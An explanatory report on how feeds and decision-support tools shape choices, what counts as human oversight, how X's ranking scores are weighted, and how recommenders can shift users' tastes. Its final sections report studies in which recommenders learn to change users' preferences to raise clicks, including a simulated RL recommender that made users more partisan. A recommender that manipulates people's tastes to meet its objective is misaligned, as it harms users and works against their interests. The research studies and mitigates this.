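# How recommender and decision-support systems steer human choices, and how this differs from losing human oversight

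## What recommender systems, decision support and human oversight are

A recommender system selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular person. A decision-support system gives a score, a forecast or a suggestion to a person who then makes a decision. Both kinds of software can change what people choose. Human oversight usually means the ability of a responsible person to understand, correct and stop a system in use. It is separate from the system's influence on choices, since people can follow a system's suggestions all day while somebody competent oversees it, and a system that influences nobody's choices can still run with no one able to stop it.

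### Three cases

On most social media, new users start by choosing whom to befriend or follow, but TikTok's home screen, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, is a personalised feed of videos. According to TikTok's outline of the process, software estimates how likely a user is to like, share, finish or skip each of many videos, combines these estimates into one score per video, and shows the videos with the highest scores. It also replaces videos that are too alike and applies the company's own rules, including one that excludes videos from account holders under 16. The user can watch a video, swipe past it, mark it "Not interested", filter out keywords or refresh the whole feed.

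A New Jersey judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial receives a Public Safety Assessment, which converts nine facts about the person (such as age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates) into points. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that these points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing a court hearing and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, and a separate flag for violence. The suggested conditions of release come from the Release Conditions Matrix, a table that each local court system writes for itself to match scores to conditions. The judge also has the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and perhaps both sides' arguments. APPR, which trains courts in using the tool, says in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that the judge always makes the final decision.

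Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a person on benefits could receive a debt notice that no official had considered. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how software divided a person's yearly income by 26, compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported, and raised a debt where the two differed. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted each recipient to check for a ready explanation.

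The feed is a recommender system, and the user chooses what to watch, but only from the videos it shows. The judge's score sheet is decision support, and the judge makes the choice, which determines whether another person is released or jailed. The debt notice is an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a person judging the case.

The sophistication of the software doesn't determine whether it recommends, supports a decision or operates without human oversight. TikTok uses several machine-learning models, and the score sheet adds up points from a published table. The Australian scheme was the simplest of the three, needing little more than division and subtraction, yet its output was the final decision.

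### Why the line between recommending and decision support is unsettled

Computer scientists disagree on whether a video feed and a judge's score sheet are the same kind of system. Ducato's *Recommender Systems* quotes a 2018 definition by Felfernig and co-authors of a recommender as "a specific type of advice-giving or decision support system". *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) also treats recommenders as a subset of decision support, but describes them differently, as software that proposes a course of action to a person at work and spares them much of the effort of gathering and weighing information. That description would nearly fit a release table that proposes conditions to a judge, but not a feed of dance videos.

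Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) define recommenders more narrowly in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*. They say a recommender helps someone who faces too many options, fits its suggestions to that person's needs and preferences, and chooses them from a fixed list. This excludes MYCIN, an early medical program that applied hundreds of rules to a patient's symptoms and proposed antibiotics, because it took no account of what the doctor or the patient preferred. They concede that the boundary is sometimes blurred, and that generative AI may blur it further, since a system that generates its suggestions has no fixed list to choose from.

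*Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations*, a short paper by Fabbri and Salgado for a 2024 workshop on algorithmic fairness, makes the fullest attempt to distinguish recommender systems from decision-support systems. It cites a 1988 complaint that decision-support systems have no accepted definition. A complaint that old is weak evidence about the field today, but the definitions just given suggest that not much has changed. One earlier proposal classified systems by subject matter: a system that deals with a single topic, such as therapy for lung cancer, gives decision support, and a system that covers many topics, such as the day's news, recommends. Fabbri and Salgado find this inadequate because it leaves out whether the person who faces the consequences has any say. Their example is advice about keeping the right heart rate. A runner's watch gives the advice to the runner, who can ignore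 it. A monitor in an operating theatre gives it to the surgeon, and the patient, who is under anaesthetic, has no say.

So they ask who decides and who bears the result. Call the technology S (system), the one who evaluates the recommendation and decides whether to follow it A (agent), and the one who bears the consequences P (patient, in the philosopher's sense of someone acted upon). Then:

- if A = P and S ≠ A, the system is a recommender, as when a YouTube user clicks on a suggested video and watches it;
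- if S, A and P are all different, it is decision support, as when a judge sets a sentence with a reoffending score in hand;
- if S = A and A ≠ P, it is automated decision-making, as when an algorithm assigned British school-leavers their exam grades in 2020 with no teacher or school in between.

Fabbri and Salgado's test is based on a good question, but it classifies some systems oddly. Jannach and colleagues mention drug recommenders built for both patients and health professionals. Under the test, the same program changes category depending on whether the patient or the doctor uses it. The test also classifies a crop-yield forecast as a recommender when a farmer consults it about her own fields, because she both decides and bears the result. Jannach and colleagues, however, say it is a mistake to call crop-yield prediction a recommender.

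It seems better to call software a recommender system if it produces an ordered selection of items, and decision support if it produces a score, forecast or suggestion, and to ask separately for every system who decides and who lives with the result. On that usage the crop forecast is decision support, even though the farmer who uses it both makes the decision and lives with the result.

### Narrowing, steering and override

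Narrowing means reducing the set of options a person sees. Steering means making a person more likely to choose one option while the others remain available. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system proposed.

TikTok's feed narrows choice heavily, showing each user a handful of videos from a very large pool. Some narrowing is unavoidable with any big catalogue, and it can help users. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that people with limited time and attention may choose more in line with their own goals once irrelevant options are removed. The judge's score sheet hardly narrows the options, since release, release with conditions and detention all remain available. If it affects the decision, it does so by steering the judge, through a high number or a suggested row in the local matrix.

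Steering covers both welcome and unwelcome influence. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish a recommendation, which proposes something the user may like, from persuasion, which tries to make the user like it. They then list manipulation, which tricks the user into a belief or an action, deception, which misstates the facts, and openly making the alternatives more burdensome. They also argue that a system does not take away someone's autonomy merely by getting them to do what they would not otherwise have done, since friends, advertising and shop layouts do that too, and nobody chooses free of all outside influence. They worry about systems that push a person's own interests aside, particularly by means the person would object to if they noticed them.

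Alexandru Mateescu's *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (4TU.Ethics, 2026) traces the term "recommender system" to a 1997 magazine introduction by Paul Resnick and Hal Varian. He argues that the name made the technology sound like a trusted adviser and hid its influence, whereas "preference shapers" would have drawn attention to it. This may attribute too much to a name, but "recommendation" is a slightly odd word for a video that is already playing when the viewer first sees it. Bonicalzi and colleagues go further and describe TikTok's users as having no control over what they are shown. That is too strong, since users have filters and a "Not interested" button, but they do respond to each video only after it has started.

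Some overrides are much harder to make than others. A viewer can swipe past a video in a second without giving a reason. A judge who releases a person with a score of 6 without the strict conditions the local matrix suggests has to be willing to stand by that decision. The Australian who received the debt notice had nothing to override because the notice was not a proposal.

### Human oversight

Human oversight concerns the system, so it needs people who can see more than the single case that an override deals with.

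Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and outputs, and intervene when necessary to make harm less likely and less severe. The ability to oversee is slightly different, since a person can have it and neglect to use it. Their condition for intervening links the two, because it requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it.

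One account of human oversight separates the people who do a task with a system from the people who oversee that work. In its hospital example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans and gives a probability, and a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer, who watches for changes in the model's performance over time (drift). They can see patterns that no single scan would reveal.

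Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the same distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops and waits, as when a machine carries out its plan only after a human approves it, the human is a gate. If the process continues, as when the machine allows a short time for a veto and then acts, the human is a switch. Baum and Laux classify oversight as a switch role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role, can monitor the process and intervene, and can thereby substantially reduce the risks. A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is a gate and not an overseer.

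By this account, the judge is a gate for the release order, which doesn't exist until she makes it, but not for the score, which is complete before she opens the file.

Researchers differ on whether a professional who corrects a system's error is overseeing the system. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report on one patient as providing real-time oversight. Baum and Laux, who also contributed to that framework, accept that one person may both correct errors and oversee the system, but they insist on distinguishing the two roles because someone who is part of a process has less distance from it. The distinction matters in practice. Suppose the points in a risk score were badly wrong for one county. A judge who distrusted the score could correct for the error in one hearing, but the same error would recur in other people's scores. Only someone who sees many cases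 and has the authority to change or withdraw the tool can fix the recurring error.

A feed may strongly steer its users while the company that runs it knows exactly what the feed is doing and could change it quickly. Strong influence therefore doesn't prove that oversight has been lost, so detecting a real loss of oversight requires a separate test.

### User, professional and operator

This report distinguishes between the user, the professional and the operator. The user is the person whose own choice the system shapes, such as the viewer of the feed. The professional, such as the judge or the radiologist, receives a system's advice and decides about someone else. The operator runs the system, sets its aims and rules, and can alter it or switch it off. The operator is usually an organisation, such as TikTok or the Australian government department.

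The literature uses these names inconsistently. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) uses "operator" for anyone who gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs, such as a clerk, and "executors" for the people who decide. Baum and Laux split the operator's role between a provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service, and a deployer, who uses it under their own authority. TikTok is both provider and deployer. The Public Safety Assessment came from a philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, but local court systems deploy it and write the matrix that turns scores into suggestions, so either might be responsible for a fault in the suggestions.

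A user is not normally an overseer, even when the user is the only human in the conversation. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a chatbot for mental health support, where the overseers are staff who monitor the exchange for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. Some people, such as the defendant and the benefit recipient, hold none of the three roles. They were not choosing anything or advising anyone, but the result affected them.

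The remark that "the algorithm decided" means different things depending on who says it. A user who blames the algorithm for an evening of videos is right that it chose which videos came up, but the user also made many small decisions to keep watching. How free those decisions were is a fair question, and an empirical one. The remark is stranger from a professional such as a judge, who is describing her own decision to follow a score and was the only person in the room with the authority to decide otherwise.

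The phrase sounds closest to literal for an automated decision, and Fabbri and Salgado write it as an equation, S = A. But their notation has no letter for the operator, who makes the decision. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the public inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which described the automation as a set of business rules that could not depart from specific, defined actions. People chose the rule of dividing a year's income by 26. They decided in advance about everyone whose figures would fail to match, and the software applied that decision to each person.

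## How a feed ranks items and narrows the choice

Most large social media platforms rank their feeds much as TikTok does, by combining predictions of what a user will do into a score for each item. The best public record of the details comes from X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and released the code of a rebuilt system in 2026.

### From a pool of posts to a screen

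A feed first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take too much computing. Li and Gao (2026) write in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the 2023 system collected roughly 1,500 posts for each request, about half from accounts the user followed. The newer system also mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The software then retrieves the strangers' posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

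Next, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. X's description lists 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post, marking it "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. Behaviour that a platform records and predicts this way is called an engagement signal. The network learns from what users did with earlier posts. It scores each post separately, so a post's predictions don't depend on the other posts in the batch.

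The software then adds the predictions up into a score (the next part explains how) and re-ranks the posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes five adjustments made after the sum. If one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score. A little-seen post from a small account can rise to around fifteenth place, which gives new authors some chance of an audience, and posts that are too alike are penalised. People chose these multipliers, which can decide which posts a user sees, although X describes the neural network as doing "all the heavy lifting".

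Finally, the system selects 50 posts, checks them for spam, violence and similar content, and displays 35. It also inserts advertisements at this point, and may rearrange ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to something suitable. A user who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool, so the new feed can look much like the old one.

### How the score works

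The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The probability is specific to one user and one post. The weight is a number the platform assigns to the action, positive for a like or reply and negative for a block or report. Li and Gao give this formula for the 2023 system, and X gives the same one for its 2026 system, so the rebuild replaced the prediction model but kept the method for combining predictions.

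Suppose a platform has two items to rank for one user, and it weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and "not interested" at −50.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.005 − 0.05 = 0.055 |
| Item B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 | 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.03 |

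Item B could be a provocative post. The user is less likely to like it than to like item A, twice as likely to reject it, and six times as likely to reply to it. With a reply weight of 10, B comes first by a wide margin. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 1, A comes first, although the user, the posts and the predictions have not changed. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform.

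The real weights have also changed. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5. If JOPR is right that a like still has a weight of 0.5, a predicted reply now counts as much as ten predicted likes, as in the example.

JOPR also gives a weight of −234 for a report. This weight is multiplied by the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not by a count of other people's reports, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the network estimates a one-in-10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points for that viewer, about as many as a 4.7% chance of a like would add. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking.

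In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that outsiders could learn more from the weights Twitter published in its first release than from the rest of the code. Twitter kept the weights out of the code itself because platforms adjust them often, and it had already updated its published file once by the time he wrote. He added that without the trained models and the user data behind them, outsiders couldn't work out why a particular post had reached a particular person. X has since released a small trained model that anyone can run, but a real feed still depends on data that only X holds.

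### Why engagement differs from what people say they want

A feed that maximises predicted engagement gives people what they want only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that it often isn't, and that this would be a problem even for a platform whose only aim was its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips and want more, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, but a host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it in either case.

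Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has probability *p* of triggering the impulsive self, which moves to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it stops wanting more, further items have no value to it. The average value of a wanted item is *v*, and the value of doing something else with the time is *W*.

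The reflective self then wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. It would like to leave after that, but it has to wait for an item that doesn't trigger the impulsive self, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average. So:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net value of the session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8, a user whose impulsive self is never triggered looks at five items and gains a net value of 2.5. If the platform switches to more compulsive content, with *p* = 0.75, the session grows to eight items and its net value falls to −0.5. If the platform instead finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.875 and *p* stays at zero, the session also grows to eight items, but its net value rises to 4. A platform that measures session length records the same improvement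 in both cases.

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and it stays away once it expects a visit to do more harm than good. The model can therefore explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Until then, every change that made the feed more compulsive would have looked like a success.

The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones. Someone who says he wants documentaries and then watches comedy all evening may have poor self-control, or he may just like comedy and prefer not to admit it. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over stated preferences (what people say they want when asked), because stated preferences may predict behaviour badly or reflect what people think a researcher would like to hear. Finding out whether stated preferences and behaviour differ much on a real feed requires measurement.

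### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, judging, among other things, how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

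Authors expressed more anger in the ranked tweets than in the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is a moderate difference. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings.) Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17, though this was a reaction to single tweets and may not last.

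Participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The overall gain is small for a system with so much data about each person, especially since the chronological list makes no predictions. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

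The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by which ones that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When asked which political posts they want, many people seem to choose ones they agree with. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility to the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side.

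The study compared feeds at only one moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, offer limited material for building a better feed. However, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) supports the main finding about emotion, as it also found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

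### What a reply means

Some engagement signals seem to be much worse guides to people's values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed by posts in their feed. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings matched perfectly, and −1 means they were opposite. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But among those posts, the ones that X's ranking promoted tended to go slightly against their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a small positive correlation for Republicans.

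Users' behaviour suggests a reason. The posts they liked and reposted fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply to argue, and X gave predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of likes. The behavioural data cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. A summary of the study by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes too far in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, because the figures for likes and reposts point the other way.

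Li and Gao have a more favourable view of replies. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies as thoughtful ones, because a reply takes effort to write. Among tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of the engagement on tweets that linked to credible news sites and 33% on tweets that linked to unreliable ones. They argue that adding the signals up gives unreliable sources an advantage, because enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. They rebuilt the 2023 system as a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage. A rule that held a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotations worked better.

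The two papers imply opposite changes to X's ranking, and both could be partly right. A reply may be a careful answer or an insult, and the formula gives both the same weight. A rule that required replies might well favour both credible news and quarrels. Both papers use data from 2024, so neither shows the effect of X's later cut in the reply weight.

### How ranking narrows the choice

Ranking narrows choice mainly because people stop scrolling. Milli and colleagues cite an average of 30 tweets viewed per session. If a feed ranks a few thousand posts, the one in 200th place may be nearly as good as the one in 20th, but it has little chance of being seen. Among the posts people do see, those near the top get more attention because people start there. This position effect can mislead the platform as well as the user. People click on the first item partly because it is first, and software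 that treats the click purely as a sign of interest will rank the item highly again.

Defaults narrow the choice further. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X opens to the "For You" feed. Users have to switch to a separate feed to see only the accounts they follow. Autoplay is similar, since the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the effect of autoplay depends on the content, much as automatic refills matter more for chips than for salad.

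Popularity bias is a tendency to recommend popular items more than people's tastes warrant. It can arise even when nobody intends to favour hits. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, considers a platform that tries to give everyone what they like but can only measure their tastes imperfectly. Suppose that 90 listeners out of 100 prefer pop and 10 prefer jazz, and that the software identifies each person's taste correctly 80% of the time. On average, it will label 8 jazz fans and 18 pop fans as jazz fans. Even a listener labelled as a jazz fan is therefore more likely to prefer pop, so the platform's best guess for every listener is pop and it recommends no jazz.

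Haupt claims to prove that the minority's music gets at most its fair share whenever the errors are symmetric between the two groups, but this is too general. With 10 jazz fans and 90 pop fans, software that is right 95% of the time labels an average of 9.5 jazz fans and 4.5 pop fans as jazz fans. Since the jazz label is right more often than not, the software recommends jazz to all 14, although only 10 listeners prefer it. The claim does hold when the errors follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the minority's share then falls steadily as the errors grow. Haupt also shows that with asymmetric errors, the share can be anything from zero to twice the minority's size.

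### More variety for each person, less overall

A recommender can widen what each person consumes and still concentrate consumption overall, as Fleder and Hosanagar showed in a 2009 simulation study. Suppose four listeners each play only one artist, all different, so each artist has 25% of the listening. A recommender then introduces all four listeners to the same fifth artist, and each splits their time equally between the old favourite and the new one. Each listener now hears two artists instead of one, but the fifth artist has 50% of all listening and the other four have 12.5% each.

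Software that recommends what similar customers bought is likely to favour popular items, because it has plenty of data about them and hardly any about obscure ones. Customers find things that are new to them, but many find the same things. Field evidence suggests that the effect depends on the details. Li and Gao cite a 2014 field study by Hosanagar and co-authors, in which personalisation made people's consumption more alike, and a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in which the design of the recommender changed how diverse sales were. A platform can also counteract concentration, as X does by ranking little-seen posts higher and an author's second and third posts lower.

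Attention on X is very concentrated. Li and Gao examined 18,884 election tweets that linked to news sites of known credibility, and the top tenth received 98.1% of the views. In their full collection of 40 million tweets, the average tweet had 2,108 views and the median tweet had 17. A purely chronological feed would also spread views very unequally, because some accounts have millions of followers while most have few, and some news interests far more people than other news. Ranking is therefore not responsible for all of the concentration.

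### The case for filtering

Defenders of recommender systems can fairly say that filtering gives people access to more than they could find unaided, since nobody could read 40 million tweets about an election, and a catalogue that no one can search offers little choice. Chris Anderson argued in 2006 that algorithms would help the "long tail", the many items that each sell rarely, because a recommender can match an obscure item to the few people who would enjoy it. Haupt quotes a 2016 finding that recommendations accounted for 80% of the roughly 160 million hours of video streamed on Netflix. This is weaker evidence that recommendations help people than it looks, because people will mostly watch what is on the screen in front of them whether or not it suits them best. The small overall preference for ranked tweets in the Milli audit is better evidence, because people judged each tweet without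 knowing which list it came from.

The alternatives also narrow the choice. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and a bestseller list shows everyone the same few hits. In Haupt's model, a platform that knows nothing about its listeners plays pop to all of them, so even crude personalisation can't reduce jazz's share. But a platform with crude personalisation may play far less jazz than one that knows everyone's tastes perfectly. People who disagree about whether recommenders narrow choice are sometimes comparing them with different alternatives.

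Feeds can also filter items by users' stated values instead of engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set how much weight their feed gave to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. Epstein, who worked on both this study and the one on X, warns that such a tool could produce feeds that do little more than echo a person's tastes. That is roughly what happened to the political tweets when Milli and colleagues re-ranked them.

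## How a recommender can change what people want

The listeners in Haupt's model prefer pop or jazz from the start, and nothing the platform plays changes that. Real tastes are less fixed. Someone who hears jazz every evening for a month may come to love it or hate it. Either would be a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants caused by exposure to a system.

### How tastes and training data form a loop

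A feed determines most of what its users see, and what they see can change their tastes. When their tastes change, they click on different things, and the platform trains its next ranking model on those clicks. The new model then recommends more of what people came to like through the old model's recommendations. The click log doesn't distinguish a lifelong jazz fan from someone who started liking jazz last month because of the feed, since both click on jazz.

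In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe two ways a recommender can change its own data. It can alter individual tastes or beliefs. For example, they cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards. It can also change who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Either change can make the recommender's predictions more accurate without making it any better at predicting the people it started with.

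Such changes may also help the software meet its objective, depending on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose a platform shows a user one of two kinds of content on each of ten occasions. The user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on varied content, however often it appears. Narrow content, such as videos about a single hobby, starts with a 0.4 chance, but each showing raises the chance by 0.1, up to 0.9.

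| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied content | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| Narrow content | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 each | 7.5 |

Software that maximises the chance of the next click selects varied content, because the chance of a click is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for narrow content. It keeps selecting varied content because the user's taste for narrow content never grows. Software that maximises clicks over all ten showings selects narrow content. The two totals are equal after three showings, so maximising clicks over four is enough to change the selection. The whole gain comes from changing the user's taste. If her taste for narrow content stayed where it began, ten showings of it would produce only 4.0 clicks.

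Optimising one step at a time can still shift the user's taste by accident. If the platform happens to show the narrow content twice, perhaps to gather data, the chance of a click rises to 0.6, and from then on the step-by-step software selects narrow content too. The numbers also don't show whether she is worse off, since a person who slowly learns to enjoy opera might follow the same curve.

X's published score is of the step-by-step kind, adding up predicted reactions to each post. Long-horizon recommenders usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work by YouTube, Meta and others that improved real recommenders this way.

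### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued in 2019 that such a recommender might learn to choose items for their long-term effect on the user as well as to suit the user's present interests.

Krueger and colleagues made part of this concern testable. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the software's results, and it is hidden if the software would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. A step-by-step recommender can have a hidden incentive to shift tastes, and they wanted to know what might reveal it.

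In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5, but a program trained only on the present round's score should defect, and with ordinary training the programs did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups the programs often learned to cooperate, although each copy's own training still rewarded only the present round. One reason is that copies that happened to cooperate had raised their own score in the next round, so they tended to survive the selection.

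The same outer layer had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that no program could benefit from conditions it had created. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news recommender.

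These are toy programs, but they suggest that a ranking model that looks only one step ahead can still shift users' tastes. A company might train many short-sighted models and keep whichever produced the most use over several months. This selection would work much like the outer layer, and could favour models that change their users even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans called the problem user tampering and defined it without reference to anyone's intentions. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect tastes.

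They then trained a reinforcement-learning recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run, it recommended 30 articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. An article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on later articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the run identifying their leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, and by then they were more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The recommendations did not change the centrist's tastes, and the recommender showed that user articles that matched them.

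Kasirzadeh and Evans built the backlash against opposing articles into their simulation. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and co-authors, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but describe their own version as greatly simplified. Their result shows that software can find and exploit such an effect where it exists, but not how strong the effect is on a real feed.

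A much simpler program, which recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stayed with whichever source had done best, collected similar total rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy even though less harmful ones did about as well. The result is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling out tampering.

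### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2022 that platforms should forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it. Their method starts from ordinary logs, which record each list of items a user saw and the item the user picked from it. The logs do not record tastes, so the method assumes that the better an item matches a person's tastes, the more likely the person is to pick it. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate the tastes that would best explain the next choice under this assumption. By doing this across many histories, it learns how tastes tend to change after people see particular items.

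The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender that no one has used yet. It estimates a user's current tastes, the new recommender produces a list, and the software simulates a choice from that list. The software adds this choice to the user's history and repeats the process. Many such runs indicate how the user's tastes would probably change.

The platform must also decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad shift. They name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all from the person's original tastes. Another is whatever change would occur if the lists were random, which is their substitute for having no recommender. They measure a departure as:

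departure = Σ over time (value of the chosen items by the person's actual tastes − value of the same items by the safe tastes)

A user's tastes have moved far from the safe path if she now enjoys videos that would have bored her on that path. To penalise such shifts, the training rewards a recommender for how much the user would value its items under three sets of tastes: her current ones, her original ones, and those she would have developed from random lists.

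Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because a simulation lets researchers read off a user's true tastes. These are the average total values for three of their recommenders:

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes after random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
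| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards one small region where their choices were more predictable. Judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The step-by-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of about 30% slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

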